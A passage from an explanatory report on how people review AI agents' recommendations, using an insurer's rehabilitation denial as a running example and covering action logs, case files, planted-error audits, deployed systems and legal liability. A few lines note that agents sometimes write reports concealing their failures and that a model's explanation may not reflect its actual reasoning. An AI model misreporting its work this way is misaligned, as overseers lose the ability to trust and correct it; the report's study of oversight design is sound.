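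A reviewer who can ask the agent about a claim still needs a link to the evidence. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that a link lets people inspect the evidence, while asking for confirmation can send them back to the system that made the claim. If the physician asks the agent whether it checked all the therapy notes, its answer is another claim she has to verify.

### Displays of uncertainty

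Some designers show reviewers how confident the system is. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested three ways to do this with 192 US adults who didn't work in medicine. Each participant answered eight medical questions with the help of AI answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, another saw a score for each step of the reasoning, a third saw uncertain words shaded in red, and a fourth saw no uncertainty information.

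None of the displays made participants more accurate. Shading individual words increased agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. Scores for each step made participants less likely to follow links or search the web, perhaps because they judged the answer by its scores instead. The scores came from a small model, GPT-4o-mini, so better estimates might have helped more. Even then, shading couldn't show a reviewer what the summary left out.

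Information from outside the model looks more promising. The accuracy figure and the ratings by other models helped physicians in the ChatGPT-5.1 trial, though the trial doesn't show how much each contributed.

Other models that rate the output are also likely to miss omissions. Fox and colleagues tested eight designs of AI checker on clinical notes that each contained a single known error. They measured how reliably each checker scored the flawed note below an intact version, where 0.5 is chance. The checkers reached 0.79 to 0.94 when facts had been added or altered, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when a fact was missing. So a good rating on the rehabilitation summary would be very weak evidence that no note was missing.

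### Recording a view before seeing the recommendation

Mitchell and colleagues propose that reviewers record their own decision before they see the agent's. People are more likely to agree with a recommendation if they see it before forming a view. The recorded decision also lets the firm check whether the agent changed the reviewer's mind, and in which direction.

The trials already described support this proposal only indirectly. All the physicians who worked with CORA, the dermatology system, answered alone first, so that study can't show whether the order helped. The physicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues improved with either order.

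The material a reviewer reads before forming a view probably matters more than the order in which she reads it. If an agent recommends a denial and the physician reads only its half-page summary before recording her decision, she will recommend a denial too, and the agreement will look like independent confirmation. If she starts with the hospital's therapy notes, she may reach a different conclusion.

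Reading the whole record before seeing the agent's recommendation would use up most of the time the agent saves. A quicker option is to have the physician first answer one factual question, such as how much therapy the patient managed at her most recent session, and on what date. To be sure of the answer, the physician has to look for the latest note. This seems a sensible compromise, though it is based on reasoning rather than a trial.

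### The agent's account and the action log

An agent can usually write a fluent account of why it recommended a denial. That account is weak evidence of what happened, because a language model generates it as text and it may not reflect what produced the recommendation. Kim and colleagues write that such an explanation describes why an answer is correct, not necessarily why the model gave it. Agents also sometimes produce reports that conceal their failures, according to Mitchell and colleagues.

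An action log is stronger evidence than the agent's own account because ordinary software can record every document the agent opens, search it runs and message it sends, regardless of what the agent later writes. If the agent writes that it reviewed all the therapy notes but the log shows that it opened only one of two, the physician should believe the log. This assumes that the agent cannot edit the log or write its own entries, which a firm should check before relying on it.

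The log can show that the agent opened a note, but not whether the note influenced the recommendation. If the agent had opened the day-five note and ignored it, the log would show nothing wrong, and the physician would have to find the error by comparing the note with the summary.

The physician can still test the written account as an argument by checking whether the facts it cites support the conclusion and whether any of them conflict. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants accepted 83.3% of Theta's wrong answers when the explanation was consistent and 69.7% when it contradicted itself. Unfortunately, the agent's account of the rehabilitation denial would be consistent, so she would find no contradiction to alert her.

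### Full logs and short case files

One objection to relying on logs is that reviewers don't have time to read them. At five seconds per entry, reading a log of 300 entries would take 25 minutes, about twice as long as the whole review in the routing example. Mitchell and colleagues add that the relevant details may be spread over components that change or disappear.

This is a good reason not to make every reviewer read the full log, but the log is still worth keeping because somebody investigating an appeal or a suspicious pattern will need it. For the daily queue, the physician could have a short case file that links to the log and the original documents.

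But a short file has to leave things out, and if the agent writes it, the note from day five will be missing again. A firm could use a second AI system to look for omissions. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes software that flags sentences in a medical record that seem important but are missing from an AI-written summary. In a preliminary study of 75 reviews, the share of omissions covered rose from 50.4% without the software to 79.0% with it, and the reviews took no longer.

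The 79.0% includes every omission the software flagged, even those the clinician missed. The share that clinicians detected themselves rose only to 60.3%, which was not a significant increase. All three clinicians were co-authors of the study.

Thorough flagging also brings back the problem of length. When Bedi and colleagues set the software to flag at least 85% of omissions on average, it flagged 62% of the sentences in the records of hospital stays. *OmitEHR* used a short list of ten passages per summary in the clinicians' test, but both clinicians agreed on only about three of the ten.

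A coverage decision makes the task easier because the physician needs only the missing facts that bear on the policy's test. Fox and colleagues' results suggest listing the relevant facts in the source and checking the summary for each one. AI checkers did badly when asked whether a note had problems. Two methods that checked the note against a list of facts from the source did better, with false alarm rates of 2.7% and 6.2%, but they still found only 24.6% and 36.9% of the notes with omissions.

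The insurer can also check for unopened documents without relying on an AI system's judgement. It can list the types of document that matter for inpatient rehabilitation, such as therapy notes, the screening before admission and the plan of care. Ordinary software can then compare the hospital's index of documents with the action log and print any of those types that the agent didn't open. Mitchell and colleagues recommend automatic checks for properties that require no judgement, and whether a file was opened is one of them. The comparison will miss a document if the hospital filed it under the wrong heading or hasn't uploaded it yet.

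A physician may be better than the software at catching omissions once she has the missing material in front of her. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment with planted errors in which physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors. People often ignore links, so the case file should open an unread note automatically instead of just linking to it.

### A one-page case file for the rehabilitation denial

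The page below lists its entries in the order the physician would see them. Ordinary software uses the action log to fill in what the agent did, and the agent writes only its recommendation and reasons. The figures are invented, and nobody has tested the page as a whole. "Experiments" in the last column means that at least one experiment supports presenting the entry this way, though not necessarily with physicians or coverage decisions.

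| Part of the page | Entry | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Legal test | "Can the patient be expected to take part in an intensive rehabilitation programme?" (policy wording, with link) | Reasoning alone |
| Relevant documents not opened | Therapist's note, day five. It opens beside this page. | Experiments show that AI summaries often omit important facts; reasoning alone for opening the note automatically |
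| Evidence used | Therapist's note, day two: tired after half an hour (with link) | Experiments: sources helped lay people reject wrong answers |
| Physician's first view | Therapy managed at the latest session, and date: ____ Provisional decision: ____ | Reasoning alone; the trials described don't isolate the effect of order |
| Agent's recommendation, hidden until the physician completes the line above | Deny, and offer a skilled nursing facility. Two sentences of reasons, no confidence score. | Experiments: explanations increased agreement with wrong answers, and uncertainty displays didn't improve accuracy |
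| Steps and tools | One search of the hospital record; one of two therapy notes opened; no messages sent (link to full log) | Reasoning alone |
| Limits of authority | May search, summarise, recommend and draft letters. May not issue a denial, contact the hospital or release records. No breach in the log. | Reasoning alone |
| Errors on similar cases | 20 wrong out of 200 recommended denials in which the agent left a therapy note unopened | Experiments in part: an accuracy figure helped physicians when combined with a rating |
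| Recent changes | New model version nine days ago; the 200 cases are older | Reasoning alone |
| Final decision | Approve or deny, with a reason that cites a document: ____ | Reasoning alone; the ICO recommends recording reasons for overrides |

The physician would read that the patient managed two hours of therapy on day five before learning that the agent recommended a denial. She might still deny the request, since specialists disagree about these cases, but she would have to explain why the later note didn't change the result. If the agent had opened both notes but misjudged them, the line for unopened documents would be empty. The physician would then have to catch the error by comparing the notes with the policy's wording, as she would have done before the insurer had an agent.

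## How review has worked in deployed systems

A well-designed case file helps only if the reviewer takes the time to read it. Records from deployed systems give some idea of how long reviewers spend on a case and how often they disagree with the software. The best-documented systems are older and simpler than AI agents, and many of the figures come from journalists or from lawsuits that no court has decided.

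### Cigna's PxDx

The US insurer Cigna keeps a list, called PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis), of the tests and treatments it will pay for with each diagnosis. According to a 2023 investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, software picked out claims that didn't match the list, and Cigna's medical directors denied them in batches as not medically necessary, without opening the patients' files.

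Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. The reporters took the numbers from internal documents, including a spreadsheet that listed how many PxDx cases each medical director had handled. Former Cigna doctors told them that these were all denials. One director denied 121,000 claims in the two months, which would take about 40 hours at 1.2 seconds each and about 10,000 hours at five minutes each.

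Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so if the figure is right, the doctors' signatures are not evidence that they reviewed the files. The figure doesn't show how many denials were wrong, though. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who led the team that created PxDx, said the system identified claims that Cigna had a right to deny.

Properly reviewing and denying a claim could cost Cigna a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of these claims were worth, so it had been paying them without review. PxDx made denying them worthwhile by skipping the review, which was the expensive part. Before adding one nerve test to the PxDx list, Cigna estimated that it would deny 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. It expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial.

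Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed when Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, even though he could hardly have documented one without a test. An outside reviewer decided in his favour seven months after the test. The second doctor's letter cited the records, so the problem at that stage was probably poor judgement, and more time alone might not have fixed it.

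Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings and denies nobody care because the reviews take place after treatment. In a follow-up by ProPublica, it also objected to the impression that it kept the savings, which it said went to its clients. In its answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to decide whether certain services were medically necessary.

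The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) allowed some of the claims in that lawsuit to proceed. Cigna's plans promise that a medical director will decide what is medically necessary, and Cigna argued that it kept this promise because doctors used the system. The judge disagreed, holding that this wording doesn't let an algorithm make the decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He also accepted the plaintiffs' argument, made under the older California law that reserves denials to clinicians, that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a claim can't oversee the software.

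At that stage the judge had to assume that most of the plaintiffs' allegations were true, so the 1.2-second figure remains unproven in court. Cigna did show that the claims of three of the six plaintiffs had never gone through PxDx. It sends a special letter with PxDx denials and had sent none to these three. Patients often can't tell how an insurer reached a decision, and these plaintiffs were mistaken about it.

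Two named plaintiffs remained in August 2026, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), which mentions a trial date of 30 November 2027. On 30 October 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent 3 million plan members, according to Hoff's *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (2026).

### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

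The nH Predict case is closer to the rehabilitation example. nH Predict, a tool developed by UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth, compares a patient with about six million earlier patients and predicts how many days of care she will need after leaving hospital. In a lawsuit filed in November 2023, patients and families allege that UnitedHealth used these predictions, instead of physicians' judgement, to stop paying for care.

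The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle at the age of 91. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of his rehabilitation, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article critical of the industry in the newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered. Lokken's family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

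According to internal documents described in the same article, naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length. Employees who missed it risked discipline. For a 19-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. If naviHealth applied the target to an average over many patients, employees could depart further from the prediction in individual cases, but they still had a reason not to disagree with the tool too often. Reviewers in that position may rarely override a prediction, even when they have the expertise and formal authority to do so.

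UnitedHealthcare says the allegations are unfounded. It told The Minnesota Star Tribune (*Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*, 2025) that only medical directors make coverage decisions, following Medicare's criteria, and that staff use the tool to suggest and plan care. This doesn't fully answer the plaintiffs, because a medical director could sign every denial herself and still base each one on the predicted number of days.

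In February 2025 the judge in the UnitedHealth case ruled that federal law barred most of the claims, but he kept two that rest on the insurance contract. According to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions under that contract. Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* reports that the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required the company to hand over at least some of the documents in six of the seven categories the plaintiffs had requested. These documents include material on whether UnitedHealth designed nH Predict to replace doctors.

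Magistrate Judge Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to seek class certification. The case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. No court has yet decided whether the tool or the physicians made the decisions.

### What reversals on appeal show about errors

The nH Predict plaintiffs allege that patients appealed only about 0.2% of denials, and that about 90% of the appealed denials were overturned. News reports and social media posts often cite the second figure as a "90% error rate" for nH Predict. At those rates, patients would have appealed 20 of every 10,000 denials and won 18. The figures don't show how many of the other 9,980 denials were correct.

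The same calculation can be done for other groups of denials. The error rates in the table are based on the assumption that every appeal was decided correctly. The lowest possible rate therefore counts only the denials that patients successfully appealed, and the highest also counts every denial that nobody appealed.

| Denials | Appealed | Overturned on appeal | Lowest possible error rate | Highest possible error rate |
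|---|---|---|---|---|
| nH Predict, as alleged | 0.2% | 90% | 0.2% | Over 99.9% |
| All Medicare Advantage prior authorization, 2023 | 12% | Over 80% | 10% | 98% |
| Skilled nursing admissions, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17% | 99% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation admissions | 31% | 43% | 13% | 82% |

The skilled nursing figures come from HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), and PALTmed (2026) summarises the method. The inspector general analysed data from 19 insurers, which together cover about 86% of Medicare Advantage members.

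Patients who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't, which would make the reversal rate higher than the error rate. But some patients with strong cases are too ill to appeal, or have no family to appeal for them. An insurer may also reverse a denial because the hospital later sent a missing document, in which case the first reviewer may not have made a mistake.

A random sample of denials avoids most of these problems. For the 2022 review, the inspector general drew such a sample and found that 13% of the denials were wrongful. That rate is far below the reversal rates in the table, although the figures cover different years and services.

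A 95% reversal rate among the denials that patients challenged is still a good reason to investigate. naviHealth denied 14% of skilled nursing requests, compared with 11% for insurers' own teams and 9% for other contractors, according to LeadingAge's *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage*. (LeadingAge represents aged-care providers, which gain when insurers approve more stays.) Insurers overturned 97% of the naviHealth denials that were appealed. But these were refusals to admit patients, whereas nH Predict estimates how long patients will need care, so the figures don't show what part the tool played.

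Whether people appeal also depends on what is at stake. Many people will pay a $350 bill to avoid an argument with their insurer. A stay in a skilled nursing facility cost traditional Medicare $16,000 on average in 2023, and a stay in a rehabilitation hospital $24,000, according to figures cited by KFF. Far fewer patients can afford those amounts themselves, so some go without the care.

A treating doctor can also dispute a denial by phone with a physician who works for the insurer, in a "peer-to-peer review". In an American Medical Association survey, only 16% of physicians who had taken part in such calls said the insurer's "peer" was often or always qualified, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site. These physicians aren't neutral, because they were mostly contesting refusals of their own requests. Still, an insurer could easily check the complaint by comparing its reviewers'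 specialties with the cases they decide.

### UK employers' use of recruitment tools

The ICO looked at how more than 30 employers use automated decisions in hiring and published its findings in March 2026. Employers often relied solely on the tools, without effective human oversight, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO Publishes Guidance Regarding Regulatory Expectations On The Use Of Automated Decision-making* (2026). They were also inconsistent in applying safeguards such as letting candidates challenge a rejection, and many didn't explain to candidates how they used automation.

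The ICO based the findings on its contact with these employers, which weren't a random sample, so the results don't show how common the problem is across the UK. Employers willing to talk to their regulator might be more careful than average, or the ICO might have chosen ones it was worried about.

Organisations describe their own oversight much more favourably. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), the draft impact assessment for its new guidance, cites government research on organisations that use AI, in which 84% said they check the outputs, 67% reported significant checking and 2% reported no oversight. Much of this AI doesn't make decisions about people, which may explain some of the difference. "Checking" can also mean very little, since the hiring manager in the ICO's example, who rejects low scorers with a click, could truthfully say that she checks the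 tool's output.

The survey figures only weakly support the assessment's conclusion that human involvement is inconsistent, because they measure how many organisations check, not how well they do it. The employer findings are better evidence. According to the assessment, many organisations also classify their systems as "decision support" because a person is involved, so they may never ask whether that involvement is meaningful.

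Earlier ICO audits of recruitment tools found some that let recruiters filter out candidates by protected characteristics, and some that inferred candidates' gender or ethnicity from their names. A manager who reviews only the shortlist can't notice good candidates the tool removed. The manager can find such errors only if the employer also provides some of the rejected applications.

### Call screeners who noticed wrong scores

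Human review worked better in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call screeners decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since 2016, software has shown them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from county records. For a time, a technical fault made some scores wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later calculated the correct scores, so they could identify the wrong ones without planting any errors.

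The screeners were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. This was probably because they had heard the caller's account, which isn't used to calculate the score, and could look at the family's records themselves. The physician in the rehabilitation case has no such independent information if she reads only the agent's summary.

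A "wrong" score in this study was one that differed from what the software should have produced. The study therefore shows that screeners noticed faulty calculations, but is weaker evidence that they recognised which children were in danger. The study is also old, and the scoring model was simple.

Later research on the county is consistent with this. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared four years of decisions with what would have happened if the county had followed the score alone. The screeners reduced the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children from 20% under the score alone to 9%.

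*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail decisions and found that 90% of the judges were less accurate than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% were more accurate. An organisation that looked only at the average would conclude that overrides do harm, and might take away the authority to override from the few people who use it well.

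These studies all concern scores, but a firm that uses an agent could copy the Allegheny method whenever it discovers a fault. Suppose an insurer learns that for three weeks its agent couldn't open therapy notes uploaded at weekends. It could rerun the affected cases, find the recommendations that change, and count how many of the wrong ones its physicians had corrected at the time. This would measure how often physicians catch an error of omission in real work, which the experiments on physicians have hardly tested.

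### Utah's staged release of prescription renewals

In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot designed to reduce physician review in stages. An AI system from Doctronic renews prescriptions for medicines patients already take. Politico reported at the time that the pilot covered about 190 common drugs and excluded some riskier ones, such as controlled substances. Physicians were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, after which the system could handle that class on its own. This account covers only the plan at launch, so it doesn't show how many errors the physicians found or how far the system's autonomy has since grown.

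Reviewing each class separately is sensible because a system that renews blood pressure tablets safely may still make mistakes with antidepressants. But reviewing 250 cases can't rule out rare errors. If the physicians found no errors, the state could be 95% confident that the error rate was below about 1.2%, by the same rule as for sampling. If the physicians caught only 60% of errors, that limit would rise to about 2%.

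The first 250 patients may also differ from later ones. Early users of a new service might be younger and take fewer medicines, so the reviews would include few dangerous drug combinations. One common drug could account for most of the 250 cases in its class, leaving few for the others. A new version of the system could make different errors. Continuing to review a random sample after the first stage would help with all three problems, and the state could require physicians to review another full batch after a major update.

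Doctronic told regulators that its system chose the same treatment as physicians in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases, according to Politico. That is encouraging, but choosing a treatment for a new complaint is different from deciding whether someone should continue a medicine. Agreement with a physician also doesn't prove that either was right.

### What an organisation should record

Cigna's spreadsheet showed how many cases its doctors handled, which is useful for managing a workforce but not for finding errors. An organisation that wants to know whether its reviewers catch an agent's mistakes should record at least the four measures below, though each can look good while review is failing.

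| Measure | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | Very short times show that nobody read the file | A reviewer can leave a file open without reading it, and an average hides the cases approved unread |
| Override rate | A sudden change suggests a new fault in the agent or a change in the reviewers | A low rate can mean a good agent or a careless reviewer, and some overrides are mistakes |
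| Seeded errors caught | The catch rate for errors of a known type | Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones |
| Reversals on appeal | Errors that mattered enough for someone to challenge | Few people appeal, and an insurer can lower the number of reversals by making appeals harder |

Review time is most informative when the organisation records it for each case, along with the documents the reviewer opened. A physician who spends 12 minutes on each of ten denials and approves 90 others without reading them has the same average as one who spends 1.2 minutes on every denial, but the two problems need different remedies.

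To check overrides, a second reviewer should decide a sample of cases again without knowing what the first reviewer or the agent decided. The sample should include both overrides and cases where the first reviewer agreed with the agent. Otherwise the organisation will learn how many overrides were wrong but not how many errors the reviewer missed. The organisation should also not set a target for the override rate, because reviewers can meet one by changing decisions at random or, as the nH Predict plaintiffs allege, by following the software.

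Seeding means planting known errors among real cases to see whether reviewers catch them. Airport security has long done this with software that adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of passengers' bags. An insurer could add summaries that omit a therapy note to the daily queue, as long as it stops each case before a wrong decision reaches the patient. It would need a fair number of these cases to estimate the catch rate well. If physicians catch 24 of 40 planted errors, the measured rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 45% to 75%.

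The type of planted error also matters. An insurer that plants only misquoted policies and wrong dates might find that its physicians catch 80% of them, spend nine minutes per case and lose few appeals. The physicians could still miss every therapy note the agent failed to open, and most of the patients affected would never know they had grounds for an appeal. The insurer should therefore plant errors like those it finds in sampling review, and change them often enough that reviewers don't learn what to look for.

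## Who is held responsible when a recommendation is followed

Courts have barely begun to settle who should pay when an insurer's physicians miss an AI agent's error and it reaches a patient. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), no court has yet divided responsibility between the organisation that runs an agent and the person who reviews its work. The nearest cases involve lawyers who filed invented precedents, an airline's chatbot and a company that sells recruitment software.

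### The person who signs

The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, a June 2023 sanctions order from the US District Court for the Southern District of New York. A passenger had sued the airline over a knee injury. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, did the research with ChatGPT, which invented several precedents. Schwartz wasn't admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed and filed the document. LoDuca checked the style and grammar but didn't look up any of the cases, because he trusted Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years.

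LoDuca was in much the same position as a physician who approves an agent's denial based on its summary. The judge found that he had acted in bad faith because he had signed without checking anything. An inadequate check, the judge reasoned, might only have been unreasonable. The judge contrasted him with a lawyer in an earlier case who had relied on a client's false sworn statement and had no reason to doubt it.

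The US District Court for the Southern District of New York imposed a joint $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. *Mata* is partly a case about a cover-up. The lawyers stood by the invented cases after their opponent reported that it couldn't find them, and LoDuca lied to get more time. The judge wrote that the record would look quite different if they had admitted the problem early.

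In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the High Court dealt with two English cases together. In one, a housing case, a junior barrister had signed a document that misstated a statute and cited cases that don't exist. In the other, according to the law firm Burges Salmon, a solicitor had relied on research that his own client had done with AI tools. The court held that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources even when someone else did the research, just as they must check a trainee's work.

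The court also said that contempt requires knowing that the material is false, or having no honest belief that it is true, so carelessness isn't enough. A careless lawyer can still face a costs order and will probably have to answer to the professional regulator. The court decided against contempt proceedings for either lawyer, as New Law Journal's *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases* (2025) reports, but referred the barrister and the solicitor to their regulators.

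It also referred the solicitor who had instructed the barrister. Edge (2025), who represented the solicitor, writes that the regulator was to examine what he had done to check the barrister's competence and experience. A person who picks the reviewer may therefore have to answer for that choice.

Sanctions have become heavier since then. *Lawyer fined $5,000 after filing ChatGPT-made fake testimony in murder case* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that the New Mexico Supreme Court fined the defence lawyer Stephen Aarons $5,000 and held him in contempt on 9 September 2026. Aarons had given ChatGPT a transcript of his client's murder trial and expected "a bulletproof summary". His brief then described testimony from witnesses who didn't exist. Aarons called this an honest mistake. The court also referred him to a disciplinary board.

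In both the Aarons case and the rehabilitation denial, an AI system made an error when summarising a long record, and the person responsible didn't go back to the record. Invented testimony is easier to catch than a missing therapy note, though, because anyone who looks for the witness in the transcript will find that she isn't there.

National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes another lawyer, who put a brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. Fourteen of the 60 cases it cited didn't exist, and he filed more false citations after the court questioned him. In February 2026 the judge entered judgment against his client without a trial because of the false citations, though the client had the least control over them. In October she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

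Reviewers can't escape responsibility by letting someone else use their name. National Law Review's *Three Strikes and You're Out* (2026) describes a New York lawyer who let others use his court account to file papers he had not written, reviewed or authorised. The court treated this as giving up duties that a lawyer can't delegate. A law firm that gave an AI agent a lawyer's filing login would face the same problem.

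Judges sometimes consider how much of a chance the signer had to check the filing. A federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over AI-generated citations, but ordered $3,000 sanctions against only two, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The third, the local counsel, said he had received the filing at the last minute, but he took responsibility for the errors.

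These cases are a limited guide to other professions. A lawyer who signs a court filing certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry, and under ABA Opinion 512 she should check an AI tool's output before she files it. She can also look up a citation in a few minutes, far less time than it takes to search a hospital record.

### The firm

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia considered a case in which no human had reviewed a chatbot's answer. Jake Moffatt's grandmother had died, and the airline's chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the cheaper bereavement fare afterwards. This contradicted another page of the airline's website. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told him.

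The tribunal called this a remarkable submission because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It awarded him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada said it would comply.

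*Moffatt* doesn't bind other courts, and with so little money at stake, neither side had much reason to argue the law at length. But it's hard to dispute its main point, that a firm that uses an AI system to deal with the public is responsible for the system's mistakes. The decision leaves open how a tribunal would divide the blame if an employee had approved the chatbot's answer.

Employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence at work, so an employee who approves a recommendation usually becomes responsible alongside the employer, not in its place. The US rule applied in *Mata* makes a law firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations except in exceptional circumstances. In *Ayinde*, the High Court told heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures to ensure everyone understands their duties when using AI, and warned that it would ask about those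 measures in future hearings.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* draws the same distinction for data protection law. The organisation has to put human oversight in place as a safeguard, but it remains accountable for the processing throughout. If a reviewer approves 300 proposals a day, her approvals are evidence that the oversight was badly designed, not that the proposals were sound.

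In the rehabilitation case, the insurer remains ultimately responsible under Medicare's rules for complying with its government contract, even if a contractor runs the agent or employs the physician. The patient may still not be compensated, since federal law barred most of the claims in the nH Predict case.

### The named executive

The UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime makes named executives at banks, insurers and other financial firms responsible for particular parts of the business. If the firm breaks a rule, the regulator can take action against the executive responsible for that area, but it must show that she didn't take the steps a person in her position could reasonably be expected to take to avoid the breach.

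The UK test is about how an executive organised and supervised the work of others, so she doesn't have to approve anything herself. FINRA Rule 3110, by contrast, requires a registered principal to review a brokerage firm's transactions. Suppose the rehabilitation denial happened at a private insurer in the UK. An executive who saw reports that physicians spent 40 seconds on each denial, and did nothing, would struggle to show that she took reasonable steps. An executive who tested the physicians with planted errors, found that they missed half and hired more staff would have a good defence, even if one more wrong denial got through.

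No published case seems to apply the reasonable-steps test to an AI agent, but a case about outsourcing is similar. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB Bank, £81,620 over a failed move to a new computer system that locked customers out of their accounts. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure the bank supervised its supplier properly, and that the bank had not obtained enough assurance that the supplier was ready. An executive who accepts a vendor's accuracy figures for an agent without testing them takes a similar risk.

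The regime remains in place. According to A&O Shearman, no firm told the Mills Review that it should change, but firms wanted clearer guidance. The review recommended that the FCA explain how senior managers can demonstrate reasonable steps as AI becomes more autonomous. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of the year on how much assurance it expects from senior managers over AI (Ropes & Gray, 2026).

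The review defends personal accountability because a firm in a technological race might otherwise treat fines as "a priced risk rather than a constraint". This argument applies better to executives than to reviewers, because executives decide how many reviewers the firm employs.

### The vendor

*Mobley v. Workday* is the leading US case on the vendor's responsibility. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that use Workday's recruitment software, and that none hired him. He alleges that the screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. Workday argued that it only supplies software and that its customers make the hiring decisions.

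In July 2024 the judge allowed Mobley's lawsuit against Workday to continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, in the legal sense of someone who acts on another's behalf. Employers had allegedly let Workday reject some candidates and recommend others, which is a traditional part of hiring. Mobley had received one rejection at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied, which made it plausible that no person had been involved. In May 2025 the judge let the age claims go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated.

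If the theory succeeds, a vendor's legal risk grows as its customers' own review becomes less thorough. But the theory depends on US employment laws that cover an employer's agents, so a patient whose insurer wrongly denied her care could not simply rely on it.

EU law gives injured people a more direct claim. The new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that the producer was careless. Bauer points out that the directive also requires companies to disclose evidence, and lets courts presume a defect or a causal link in some cases where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date.

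The directive covers death, injury, and some damage to property and data. It doesn't cover a refused loan or discrimination, because neither involves those kinds of harm. A patient in the EU who lost therapy as in the rehabilitation case could have a claim if the loss left her with a lasting disability, though she might struggle to prove that the missed days caused it.

The vendor would probably reply that a physician was supposed to check every denial. Under the directive, a producer's liability to the injured person isn't reduced because a third party contributed to the damage, so the physician's mistake wouldn't reduce what the vendor owed the patient. The vendor could still argue that the agent wasn't defective when used as instructed. The patient's lawyer could answer that courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use a product, and that the experiments on automation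 bias show that careless approval is foreseeable.

"The vendor" may also be more than one company. Nannini and colleagues explain that under the EU's AI Act, the company that trained the language model and the one that built the agent can be separate, with different duties. A proposed directive on AI liability would have made it easier to obtain evidence in claims based on fault, but the European Commission dropped it from its work programme in February 2025.

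### What contracts can shift

The insurer and the vendor can agree in advance who pays. Suppose the insurer settles claims for $2 million after the agent skipped later therapy notes for several months. Its contract with the vendor makes the vendor cover losses from software faults, but only up to one year's fees, or $600,000. The insurer bears the other $1.4 million. It may recover nothing if the vendor can show that the insurer's own instructions caused the fault.

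Regardless of the contract, the insurer must still have a qualified professional review each denial, and the regulator can penalise the insurer. In the UK, FCA rules also forbid firms from insuring themselves against FCA fines. Under the Product Liability Directive, a producer can't use a contract to exclude its liability to the injured person.

A contract can require the vendor to supply complete action logs, announce model changes before they take effect and let the insurer test new versions. The control these terms give the insurer may be worth more than the indemnity. Without them, the insurer is responsible for an agent whose behaviour it can't properly inspect.

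#### How large a penalty will courts enforce?

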